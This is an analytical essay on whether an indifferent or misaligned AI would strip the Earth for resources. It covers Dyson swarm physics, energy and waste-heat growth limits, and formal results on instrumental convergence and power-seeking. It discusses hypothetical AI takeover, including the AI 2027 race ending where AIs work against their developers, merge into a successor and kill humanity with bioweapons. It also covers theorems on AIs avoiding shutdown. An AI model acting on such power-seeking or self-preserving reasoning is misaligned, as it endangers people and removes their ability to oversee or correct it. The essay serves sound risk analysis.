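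Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits, which limits how light a collector can be. Wright calculates that the push balances the Sun's gravity on a sheet of about 0.8 grams per square metre. Sunlight pushes a lighter sheet away from the Sun unless the sheet can transfer the momentum to something else. A sheet exactly at the limit can hover in place instead of orbiting, so engineers call it a statite, short for static satellite.

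A sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, one astronomical unit (AU), would have about 600 million times the area of the Earth's surface, according to the *Dyson Sphere FAQ*. At Wright's limit its collectors would weigh 2 × 10²⁰ kg, about a tenth of the mass of the asteroid belt. A layer one millimetre thick at the same distance would take 5 per cent of the Earth's mass, according to *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024).

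In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), the solar-energy researcher Ian Marius Peters proposes a partial sphere of ordinary silicon solar cells at 2.13 AU, well outside the Earth's orbit. His figures imply a layer about 0.2 millimetres thick. In *Ground to Dust* (2025), the astronomer Brian Lacki considers much heavier habitats or machinery, with the same mass per square metre as a layer of water one metre deep. He finds that a full swarm of these at 1 AU would have the mass of 47 Earths.

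| Swarm | Mass (kg) | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Foil at Wright's limit, 1 AU | 2 × 10²⁰ | A tenth of the asteroid belt |
| Peters's partial silicon sphere, 2.13 AU | 1.3 × 10²³ | 40 per cent of Mercury |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors, Mercury's distance | 1.7 × 10²³ | Half of Mercury |
| One-millimetre layer, 1 AU | 3 × 10²³ | 5 per cent of the Earth |
| Lacki's habitats, 1 AU | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 47 Earths |
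| Dyson's biosphere, 2 AU | 2 × 10²⁷ | Jupiter |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten million, mostly because Dyson's design had to house people, while a machine that needs only power can build with foil.

Using foil also removes most of the heat problem, because the builder has to lift much less material. At Mercury's distance, a swarm at Wright's limit would weigh 3.4 × 10¹⁹ kg. Even if half the material lifted were waste, the builder would need only about one five-thousandth of Mercury. With the planet's surface at 1,000 K, lifting that much would take under five years if each joule of lifting produced one joule of heat, and about 40 years if it produced nine.

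An AI that can build collectors from foil does not need the Earth's rock to enclose the Sun. This strengthens the case that it would not use humans as material, at least until it also wants matter for computers. But a light swarm can block as much sunlight as a heavy one, and can do so sooner, so humans could be displaced earlier.

### Keeping the collectors from colliding

A swarm needs constant attention to keep its collectors from colliding. Lacki calculates that without it, in a swarm of randomly arranged orbits, the average time before a collector hits another is roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky, seen from the star, that the collectors cover. For a full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this is 0.16 years, or about two months.

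The first collisions also make later ones more frequent, because two collectors meeting at tens of kilometres per second break into hundreds of fragments, each able to destroy another collector. Lacki estimates a timescale of 0.0063 years, or just over two days, for this cascade in the same random swarm. The collisions grind the swarm down to dust, which sunlight may then blow out of the system.

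Careful builders would arrange the orbits so that no two cross. Lacki's best arrangement is a set of circular belts, each slightly farther out and more tilted than the one before. The planets' gravity would gradually disrupt these orbits. Jupiter's pull stretches steeply tilted circular orbits into long ellipses, which is called the Lidov–Kozai effect. This would destroy an unattended swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun in a few hundred thousand years. A heavy swarm's own gravity also disturbs its orbits. By Lacki's formula, the swarm that weighs 47 Earths would last about 7,000 years.

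An AI that stayed to look after its swarm could prevent all this. Collectors can tilt to steer with the pressure of sunlight, and Lacki finds that sunlight alone may be enough to cancel the planets' pull in a system like ours. Curtis and colleagues likewise expect light collectors to steer without fuel. Instability therefore means that an active AI would have to keep steering its collectors, but it doesn't stop the AI from building a swarm.

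Lacki also suggests that builders might protect their swarms by removing the planets that disturb them. Dismantling the Earth would take about a week of the Sun's output, and Lacki estimates that ejecting a planet like Jupiter from the system would take decades of it. Protecting a swarm would therefore give an indifferent AI a reason to destroy the Earth even if it had no use for the rock, but the reason looks weak because Jupiter causes much of the disturbance and steering the swarm with sunlight takes far less work than demolishing a planet.

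### What a swarm does to the Earth's light and temperature

Suppose an AI builds the Mercury swarm and makes no allowance for the Earth. With a doubling time of 8.5 months, the swarm covers about 0.1 per cent of the sky around the Sun seven years before it is finished, which is about as much as sunlight already varies over the Sun's eleven-year cycle. It covers 2 per cent four years before the end, 5 per cent three years before, 14 per cent two years before and half 8.5 months before.

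People who judged the danger by the brightness of the sky would therefore see almost no change for most of the project. A faster industry that doubled every 24 days would leave them even less time, since the cover would grow from 5 per cent to full in about three and a half months. These figures assume that growth stays exponential to the end. An industry that ran into other limits first would darken the sky more slowly.

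The Earth might also lose its light earlier than the average suggests. Mercury's orbit is tilted by only seven degrees from the Earth's, and moving material into a steeply tilted orbit takes a lot of energy, so the first collectors would probably stay near the planets' orbital plane. A band reaching seven degrees to either side of the Earth's orbital plane covers only 12 per cent of the sphere. If the AI filled that band first, the Earth could be in full shade with seven-eighths of the swarm still to build. An AI that cared could leave a gap for the Earth, though how much it would lose by doing so is disputed.

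A completed swarm would certainly end photosynthesis on Earth, and with it nearly all of the food supply. Whether it would also freeze the Earth, as writers often say, depends on what happens to the waste heat. Energy that a swarm collects and uses turns into heat, which the swarm has to radiate away. A closed swarm at Mercury's distance would radiate at around 630 K. If it radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power as it does now, but all of it as infrared that plants can't use, so the planet would be dark but not necessarily cold. It would freeze if the AI sent the heat in other directions, for example above and below the plane of the planets, or used the energy to launch things out of the solar system.

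Collectors outside the Earth's orbit would not block its sunlight, but they would warm the planet by sending some of their heat back inward. A closed black sphere at 2.13 AU would be at about 270 K and would radiate about 300 watts onto every square metre of the Earth, day and night. The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from the Sun. By a simple calculation, the extra heat would warm the Earth by around 60 degrees. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports 140 degrees of warming from Peters's study. The warming depends on how much heat and light the inner surface sends back, but either increase would kill nearly everything on the planet's surface.

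Peters looked for a design that people could survive. Solar cells work badly when hot, and he concluded that only a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit could stay cool enough for them and let life on Earth continue. pv magazine reports that a sphere at 1 AU would reach about 400 K and its cells could convert at most 25 per cent of the light. His example at 2.13 AU covers 22 per cent of the sphere and yields 4 per cent of the Sun's output as electricity, or 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts. It would warm the Earth by just under 3 degrees, about as much as greenhouse gas emissions are on course to. Peters says that even this would need a system to control the planet's temperature.

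Peters's sphere is therefore a compromise that its builder would have to want. Covering a given share of the sky takes 30 times as much collector area at 2.13 AU as at Mercury's distance. An indifferent AI using heat engines, which tolerate higher temperatures than solar cells, would have good reason to build closer to the Sun.

### Taking matter from the Sun

Some writers think a swarm would be only a temporary stage. The Sun burns its hydrogen slowly, at a rate nobody controls, and it holds nearly all the matter in the solar system. An advanced builder might prefer to remove that matter, a process engineers call star lifting, and use it in its own reactors and machines.

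Lifting one kilogram from the Sun's surface out of its gravity takes 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, about 3,300 times as much, so lifted hydrogen could easily supply the energy for its own removal. The Sun's entire output, used without losses, could lift an Earth's mass of gas in about 95 years. Nearly all of this gas would be hydrogen and helium. Heavier elements make up only about 1.4 per cent of the Sun's mass, but that is still well over 4,000 times the mass of the Earth.

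The Earth's rock and metal would add almost nothing to that total, but they take far less energy to extract than the Sun's heavy elements. Getting a kilogram of heavy elements from the Sun means lifting about 70 kg of gas, which takes some 1.4 × 10¹³ joules. Taking apart the Earth requires about 4 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram, roughly 300,000 times less. An indifferent AI that started with the material needing the least energy would use up the rocky planets, including the Earth, long before the Sun became a better source of metal. Even if it started with the Sun, people on the Earth would not be safe, because star lifting eventually removes the star they depend on.

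### Searches for swarms around other stars

Astronomers might be able to detect a swarm around another star, because it would block some of the star's visible light and give off the same energy as infrared. Curtis and colleagues expect swarm temperatures from about 100 K up to the melting point of the building materials, between 1,000 and 3,000 K. The temperature would also be a clue to how much material the builders used. According to the figures in *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?*, our asteroid belt has enough material for a swarm one millimetre thick only out to 0.09 AU from the Sun, where its temperature would be 1,000 K. The Earth's mass would be enough for a swarm of the same thickness out to 4.5 AU, where its temperature would be 140 K.

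Ordinary dust does the same thing to starlight. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), which used data from an infrared satellite launched in 1983, notes that a dying carbon-rich star inside a thick, cool dust cloud looks much like a Dyson sphere. Astronomers therefore need to know a star's type and distance before they can call its infrared light suspicious.

Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University in Sweden, examined about five million stars. It combined distances and visible-light measurements from the Gaia spacecraft with near-infrared measurements from the 2MASS survey and longer-wavelength ones from the WISE satellite. In 2024 the team announced seven candidates that emitted more infrared than it could easily explain. All seven were red dwarfs, which are smaller and dimmer than the Sun.

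Radio astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of the seven. Distant galaxies full of dust, with active black holes at their centres, give off both radio waves and infrared. WISE's images are too blurred to separate such a galaxy from a star in front of it. Such alignments are rare, but a few should occur by chance among five million stars. The other four candidates may have the same explanation, and nobody has shown that any of the seven is artificial.

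A newer proposal is to look for the remains of swarms. If neglected swarms grind down to dust, some of it should drift between the stars, and the Moon's surface has been collecting dust for about four billion years. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, calculate that finding no artificial grains in one cubic metre of lunar soil would mean Sun-like stars have not typically scattered more than about a tenth of an Earth mass of durable artificial dust over the galaxy's history. Nobody has yet carried out the search. Finding no grains would count against swarms of heavy habitats, but it would not rule out swarms like Armstrong and Sandberg's, since all of Mercury amounts to only about a twentieth of an Earth mass.

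Someone might take the lack of any confirmed swarm as a sign that advanced AIs don't consume their solar systems. That depends on how many civilisations have built such AIs where our telescopes could have noticed the result. Suppose that there is a probability q of at least one. If AIs always build lasting, visible swarms, the chance of seeing none is 1 − q. If they never do, the chance is 1. For someone who began by considering the two equally likely, seeing none lowers the probability of "always" from one half to

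(1 − q) / (2 − q)

If q is 10 per cent, this is 47 per cent, which is hardly a change. If q is 90 per cent, it is 9 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on q, which is uncertain by many powers of ten.

Armstrong and Sandberg interpret the lack of evidence for alien civilizations differently. They calculate that probes leaving two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than two million galaxies. Because expansion looks so easy, they argue that the absence of visitors makes it more likely that technological life is extremely rare, or that something usually destroys it early. An AI that killed its makers and then enclosed its star would be a poor candidate for that destroyer, because astronomers could see its swarm just as well as one its makers had built.

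## Growth models and the order in which limits are reached

Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm grows from one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which is uninhabited. The factories that could make the first panels are on Earth, so an AI-run industry would have to grow here for some time before it could expand elsewhere. The Sun emits about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, but energy use on Earth can rise only a few hundredfold before the planet becomes very bad for people.

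### Counting limits in doublings

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when a growing demand for energy would run into a series of physical limits. They assume that demand grows at a constant rate:

D(t) = D(0)e^(rt)

D(0) is humanity's present energy use, which they put at 633 exajoules a year (2 × 10¹³ watts), r is the growth rate and t is the time in years. Demand reaches a limit of size L at

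t = k / r, where k = ln(L / D(0))

k measures how far away a limit is, and r measures how fast demand approaches it. Dividing k by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the number of times demand has to double to reach the limit.

| Limit | k | Doublings | Doubling every 5 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all sunlight striking the Earth | 9.1 | 13 | 65 years | 13 years | 13 months |
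| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to boiling point | 10.0 | 14 | 72 years | 14 years | 14 months |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 44 | 220 years | 44 years | 44 months |

For example, suppose an industry used as much energy in 2030 as humanity does now, and its energy use doubled every year. By 2043 it would use as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and by 2074 as much as the whole Sun gives off.

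Nachtrieb and Smith use growth of 15 per cent a year, a doubling time of 4.6 years, as their fast case because AI's electricity demand has grown at about that rate over the last five years. If all of humanity's energy use grew at this rate, the boiling point would be 67 years away. But data centres use less than a three-hundredth of that energy, by Gurses's figures. Growing at 15 per cent a year from their present size, they would take almost 40 years to match what humanity uses today. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, which models the growth of AI and everything else separately, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100.

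The paper also treats AI as a source of energy demand and doesn't discuss who controls it. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if people accepted the paper's conclusion that growth must move into space. The arithmetic is easy to check, though, and most of it is correct.

If engineers can make fusion work, the heat would probably become unbearable before fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could supply more than twenty million times as much energy as the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium. An industry growing at 15 per cent a year would have used less than a hundred-thousandth of that deuterium by the time the surface boiled. Without fusion, an industry that doubled every five years would use up the other fuels after about seven doublings. Burning the coal, oil and gas would also release enormous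 amounts of carbon dioxide, which the model leaves out.

### When the Earth gets too hot for people

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. If the energy comes from fusion or from fuel in the ground, this heat adds to what the Sun supplies, and the planet warms until it radiates the extra away. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at only 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. Waste heat would have to double about six times to match the effect of those gases.

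Nachtrieb and Smith's value of 10.0 for the boiling point appears to rest on the wrong starting temperature. They set the heat the Earth radiates equal to the sunlight it absorbs, which gives 255 K, or −18 °C. That is the temperature the Earth seems to have when seen from space. The surface averages 288 K, because the atmosphere traps heat. Humanity's energy use is about one 6,050th of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so starting from the surface temperature gives

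k = ln[6,050 × ((373 / 288)⁴ − 1)] = 9.3

The correction moves the boiling point one doubling earlier and does not change the order in which the limits are reached. An error of this kind matters little when each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

People would be in serious trouble long before the surface boiled. Balbi and Lingam's model starts from the surface temperature and gives a warming of

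ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q / A)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is the heat from industry and A is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. For a warming of 5 degrees, Q / A has to be 0.071, which means energy use of about 430 times today's level, or roughly nine doublings. They also discuss several thresholds for harm, drawn from earlier research on heat stress, extinctions and climate.

| Warming | Possible effect | Energy use compared with today | Doublings |
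|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | – | 430 times | 8.8 |
| 6 °C | Collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 520 times | 9.0 |
| 12 °C | Large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals | 1,100 times | 10.1 |
| 42 °C | The Earth begins to lose its oceans | 4,400 times | 12.1 |
| 85 °C | The surface reaches boiling point | 11,000 times | 13.4 |

These figures probably overstate the time available. The model keeps the atmosphere fixed, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam tested their formula on heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36 degrees of warming where full climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54. If the true response were three times as strong as in the formula, 5 degrees of warming would come after about seven doublings.

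If industry stays on Earth, people lose their habitat more than thirty doublings before industry uses all of the Sun's output. When the Earth has warmed by 5 degrees, industry is using about one part in 44 billion of the Sun's light. The rest doesn't help anyone, because the AI has not yet reached it. If industry doubles every year, the damage comes in year nine and the full Dyson swarm in year 44.

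An indifferent AI would also have little reason of its own to stop at 5 degrees. Furnaces, motors and many computer chips work in heat that would kill a person. Cooling them gets harder as the air warms, but heat becomes a serious problem for people several doublings before it does for the machines.

### Sunlight heats less but takes the land

Solar power collected on the ground is the best way to avoid the waste-heat limit. The sunlight would reach the Earth anyway, so panels add heat only by absorbing light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that panels add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they take from sunlight.

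That ceiling assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power. A panel that converts a quarter of the light could add as much as 1.2 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. The true figure would be lower, because clouds reflect much of the light that the Earth sends back to space, and panels on the ground wouldn't change the clouds. In the same model, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 degrees, which is deadly but well short of boiling.

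With solar power, the AI runs short of land. Sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, and about half of that gets through the air and clouds. If panels covered all the Earth's land and turned a quarter of the remaining sunlight into electricity, they would yield 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, around 320 times humanity's present energy use. An industry that started at humanity's present energy use would need all the land after a little over eight doublings. Covering all the oceans with floating panels as well would allow fewer than two more doublings.

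An AI that relied on fusion would therefore overheat people at about the same stage as one that relied on sunlight would take their farms and cities. Either AI would displace people even if it wanted nothing from their bodies.

### Earth first or space first

All of this changes if the industry leaves early. The energy needed to lift one kilogram out of the Earth's gravity is

g × R = 9.8 × 6.37 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10⁷ joules

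or 17 kilowatt-hours, slightly more than the electricity it takes to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. Reaching a low orbit takes about half as much. Chemical rockets use roughly ten times the ideal amount, around 3 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram, because they have to lift their own propellant as well.

Launching a solar panel can be worthwhile even if it takes that much energy. In an orbit with constant sunlight, a panel receives 1,360 watts per square metre, about eight times the average on the ground. A panel that weighs one kilogram per square metre and converts a quarter of the light would take about ten days to generate the energy used to launch it. A panel ten times as heavy would take a little over three months. A three-month delay is large for an industry that doubles every month, though small for one that doubles every year.

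Moving only the panels into space would make matters worse for people. If the AI beamed the power down to factories on Earth, all of it would add heat to the planet, and Earth's size would no longer limit the supply. To avoid this, the machines that use the power have to move too. Computers are the easiest to move because they produce information, which can be sent back to Earth without shipping anything. Nachtrieb and Smith note that companies are already planning data centres in orbit.

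Some people object that mining companies dig in Australia even though the asteroid belt contains far more metal than anyone could need. An AI would find spaceflight easier than people do, but it would find strip mining easier too. Its choice would depend on which took fewer resources at the time, and on a planet that already has roads, ports and power stations, that is usually mining the nearest ore.

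This is a good argument about the early years, but it weakens as the industry spreads, because Australian ore is cheap mainly for customers on Earth. To supply a factory in orbit, lifting a kilogram off the Earth takes about 22 times as much energy as lifting it off the Moon. Once enough factories were in space, the Australian mine would be far from most potential customers.

The AI would still have to get that many factories there. Suppose it launched one square kilometre of light panels, weighing 1,000 tonnes. The launch would use only as much energy as humanity now uses in 15 seconds. But the panels would produce just 340 million watts, and an industry starting from there would have to double sixteen times to match humanity's present energy use. If industry on Earth doubled at the same pace, it would warm the planet by 5 degrees after the ninth doubling.

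A large move into space would be much faster. Once its industry on Earth had doubled six times, an AI could send each new generation of machines into orbit instead of installing it on the ground. By then, waste heat would have warmed the Earth by less than a degree, or solar panels would cover about a fifth of the land. Total growth would continue almost as before, with a delay for launching the machines and making them work in a vacuum.

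In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. The launch figures make that plausible for light equipment. But smelters and chip factories weigh far more relative to the power they use, and nobody has built a version of either that can copy itself in space, so the delay could be much longer.

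However, an AI can send machines to the Moon and keep building in Australia, and an indifferent AI gets more by doing both as long as expanding on Earth is still easy. Going to space early protects people only if the AI also stops expanding on Earth. It might stop because it cares about people a little, because people can still make it stop, or because building in space has become so much easier that it has no reason to build on Earth.

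Stopping sets an industry back more when its doubling time is shorter. Losing a month leaves an industry that doubles every year 6 per cent smaller at any later date than it would have been, but leaves one that doubles every month half the size, which could be decisive against a rival.

### How fast an industry could double

The world economy now doubles about every twenty years. By Balbi and Lingam's figures, humanity's energy use has risen about thirtyfold since 1800, which is about five doublings. Nine more doublings within a decade would need a different kind of economy, in which machines build more machines.

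In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Fin Moorhouse interviews the physicist Damon Binder, who has tried to estimate how long an economy would take to produce a second copy of itself if labour were free. Binder uses input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other. He finds that the economy would double roughly once a year, even on conservative assumptions and with heavy regulation. He also argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier and that competition makes it difficult for anyone to hold back.

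Binder's case in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* depends on AI that can do human work, including operating robots, at a competitive cost. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show an explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That objection seems fair, because an input-output table shows what factories could produce if there were no obstacles, and there can be many obstacles to building something like a smelter.

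Robot production today grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that it doubles about every three years on average across all types of robot. Output can't rise much above this trend until new factories open. Humanoid robots also need precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. The present supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly thirty times current output, and Epoch AI expects that limit to rise.

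The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers much faster growth possible in the long run. It notes that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that plants and insects can multiply in weeks. An economy of well-designed robots might eventually multiply as fast as they do. Living things show that physics permits fast copying, but an insect finds its food already made, while a chip factory needs thousands of purified materials from other factories.

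Many people doubt that anything grows exponentially for long. Growth in nature usually follows an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then flattening as food or space runs out. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list reasons why AI's energy demand might slow, including expensive electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text for training.

The objection is strong against the dates in the table, since an industry that levelled off after six doublings would never heat the planet much or build a swarm. But it does not change the order of the limits, because any industry that grows on Earth has to pass 430 times today's energy use before it can reach twenty trillion times, whatever the shape of the curve. Growth might also level off because the AI has run out of room, in which case it would slow just as the land and air that people depend on became the nearest resources left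 to take.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project included that situation in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast published in 2025. In the "race" ending, one of two, an American company ignores signs that its AI is working against it, and the AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027.

During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AIs direct the building of robot factories. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month, 24 times the number of humanoids that Epoch AI thinks the current supply of reducers would allow. This robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy speeds up its growth. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs, which both have their own goals, agree to replace themselves with a joint successor.

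By early 2030 factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, leaving only the places people occupy. The AI easily gets permission to expand there. For about three months it builds around people, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides people are too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. By 2035 it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material to form rings of satellites around the Sun.

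This scenario is an unusually explicit case of resource exhaustion. The AI leaves people alone while there is free land and sea, and kills them soon after both run out. It has no use for their bodies as material and kills them because they are in the way, years before it makes much use of the Sun. Ten trillion tonnes would be less than a thousandth of the mass of the lightest full Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance.

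However, the free land seems to run out too early. In the scenario, economic growth speeds up by a factor of about thirty, which would cut the doubling time from twenty years to around eight months. If the robot economy already used as much energy by mid-2028 as all of humanity does now, which is a generous assumption, it would use about eight to ten times as much by mid-2030. Solar panels on about 3 per cent of the world's land could supply that. Factories, mines and pollution also take up space, and the zones may be small because governments drew them that way, but an industry of that size would still be several doublings short of filling the planet.

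In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland gives a slightly different explanation. He calls the outcome "overdetermined" once everyone defers to AIs whose goals conflict with ours, and he describes the bioweapon as one mechanism the group chose for concreteness. In his account, the AIs are in no hurry and wait until they are nearly certain they could survive without people. A shortage of land then explains why they act in a particular month, once self-sufficiency has made it possible for them to act.

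The authors have since changed their forecasts several times. Lifland says 2027 was close to the year they thought AI was most likely to automate all human work, though some of their median estimates were later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

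In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months after a slightly stronger version arrives in the scenario. The group also revised its model to include the time needed to train each new AI, which somewhat slows the later progress to superintelligence. Its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down.

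These revisions concern how soon AI will automate software and research. They would change when the zones fill up, but an industry confined to the Earth would still run out of room long before it ran out of sunlight.

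## Formal results on whether an AI would acquire resources without limit

An AI-run industry will outgrow the Earth only if the AI wants it to keep growing. The usual reason to expect this is that resources help with almost any goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that highly capable AI systems of nearly any design would have "basic AI drives" to stay in operation, keep their current goals and gather resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had already imagined a machine that turns the Earth into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture.

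Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis, which makes two claims. The first is that certain things, including resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Most of the later argument is about how to get from the first claim to the second.

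### The region model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to express the intuition mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They were responding in part to Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

Their universe consists of n regions. Each region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent's action there determines its next state. The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions. Some actions need resources and some produce them, and the regions affect each other only through this pool. The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up a utility for each region:

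U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

It then carries out whichever possible plan leads to the highest score. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's utility is the same in every state.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields more. Solar panels are the standard example, since they eventually give back the energy that went into making them. (Strictly, the definition requires the resources back at the end of every time step, so a step has to be long enough for the panels to pay for themselves.)

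Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about cheap lunches:

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that its best plan leaves spare, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
2. If those resources would also let the agent score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every best plan takes resources from the region.
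3. The second result still holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state can matter to it.

To prove the second theorem, let u be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources, and v the score it can get with them. An indifferent agent gets the same utility c from the region either way, so it compares u + c with v + c and takes the resources whenever v > u. In the third theorem, the region's state can change the score by at most Δ, so the agent takes the resources if v > u + Δ.

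### A two-region example

The paper illustrates the theorems with a world made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0.

Suppose that space has ten bits, all 0, and the Earth has four bits in the pattern 1010, which its inhabitants prefer. The agent wants as many 1s in space as possible and is indifferent to the Earth. If it leaves the Earth alone, it has to burn five of the bits in space to change the other five, so it scores 5. If it burns the Earth's four bits first, it can use that energy to change four of the bits in space, then burn three of the remaining six to change the last three, for a score of 7.

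| Situation | Score if it leaves the Earth alone | Score if it burns the Earth | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bits in space, agent indifferent to the Earth | 5 | 7 | Burn |
| A thousand bits in space | 500 | 502 | Burn |
| Ten bits, but reaching the Earth uses 2 units of energy | 5 | 6 | Burn |
| Ten bits, but reaching the Earth uses 5 units of energy | 5 | 4 | Leave alone |
| Ten bits, and the agent values the pattern 1010 at 1 point | 6 | 7 | Burn |
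| Ten bits, and the agent values the pattern 1010 at 3 points | 8 | 7 | Leave alone |

The second row applies to the argument that the solar system is big enough for an AI to spare the Earth. Making space a hundred times larger shrinks the relative gain from 40 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but the absolute gain is still two points, and an agent that wants the highest possible score takes it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore argue that showing there is more energy elsewhere isn't enough. Someone who expects an indifferent AI to leave the Earth alone has to show that stripping it would use up more resources than it yielded.

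They doubt that anyone can show this, because the Earth's surface is rich in energy from sunlight and living matter. Human resistance could make taking resources harder, as in the fourth row, and trade could be the easier way to get what people have. But they expect neither to protect people from an AI much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Caring about the Earth doesn't necessarily protect it either. If the agent valued each 1 on the Earth at two points, it would turn the Earth's 1010 into 1111. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that human preferences are complicated and that an AI's goals are unlikely to match them by accident.

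This behaviour is easier in the model than it would be in reality. The agent scores only the final state, so it loses nothing by waiting, and it can act in every region at once, so work on the Earth never slows down work in space. It also knows the result of every action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the model can't be used to predict when an agent with limited knowledge would begin to act this way.

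The second theorem is also weaker than it may sound. It guarantees only that the AI takes at least one action that yields resources, and installing a single solar panel in the Sahara would satisfy it. In the example, the AI strips the Earth completely because every part of it is worth burning and the AI always has more uses for resources in space.

### What Turner and his colleagues proved about power

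The region model starts with an agent whose goals are fixed. In 2021 Alexander Turner and four colleagues asked instead what share of possible goals would lead an agent to seek power. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes their proofs and extends them.

They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state s as

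Power(s) = (1 − γ) / γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for s itself and V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly, a powerful state is a good place to be if you don't yet know what you will want.

The first theorem in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" shows that if one state offers every option another does, apart from a relabelling of the states, it has at least as much power for most reward functions. The second shows that actions which keep more options open tend to be the best ones. "Most" means that when any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, the result holds for at least half of the arrangements.

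Suppose a machine can either switch itself off or stay on and settle in one of two other states, and these three states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign the rewards. For a patient machine, switching off is best in two of them and staying on is best in the other four. With 99 other states instead of two, and a different reward in each state, switching off would be best in one arrangement in a hundred.

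The count gives equal weight to every arrangement of the rewards, as if nobody had a reason to give one state the high reward rather than another. The 2021 proofs also assume that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner's dissertation relaxes the second assumption and covers a wide range of decision-making procedures, provided that changing some setting can redirect them toward different outcomes. He also shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

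Power in these theorems means having options, and the model does not represent matter or energy. Turner and his colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. The conjecture is plausible, since an AI with the Sun's whole output can do anything that an AI with one power station can do, and much more.

### Gallow's random desires

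Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also assumes that an agent's desires are random, but he reaches a much weaker conclusion. He represents desires by giving every possible history of the world a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. He then asks which choices a rational agent would be more likely to make than if it chose at random.

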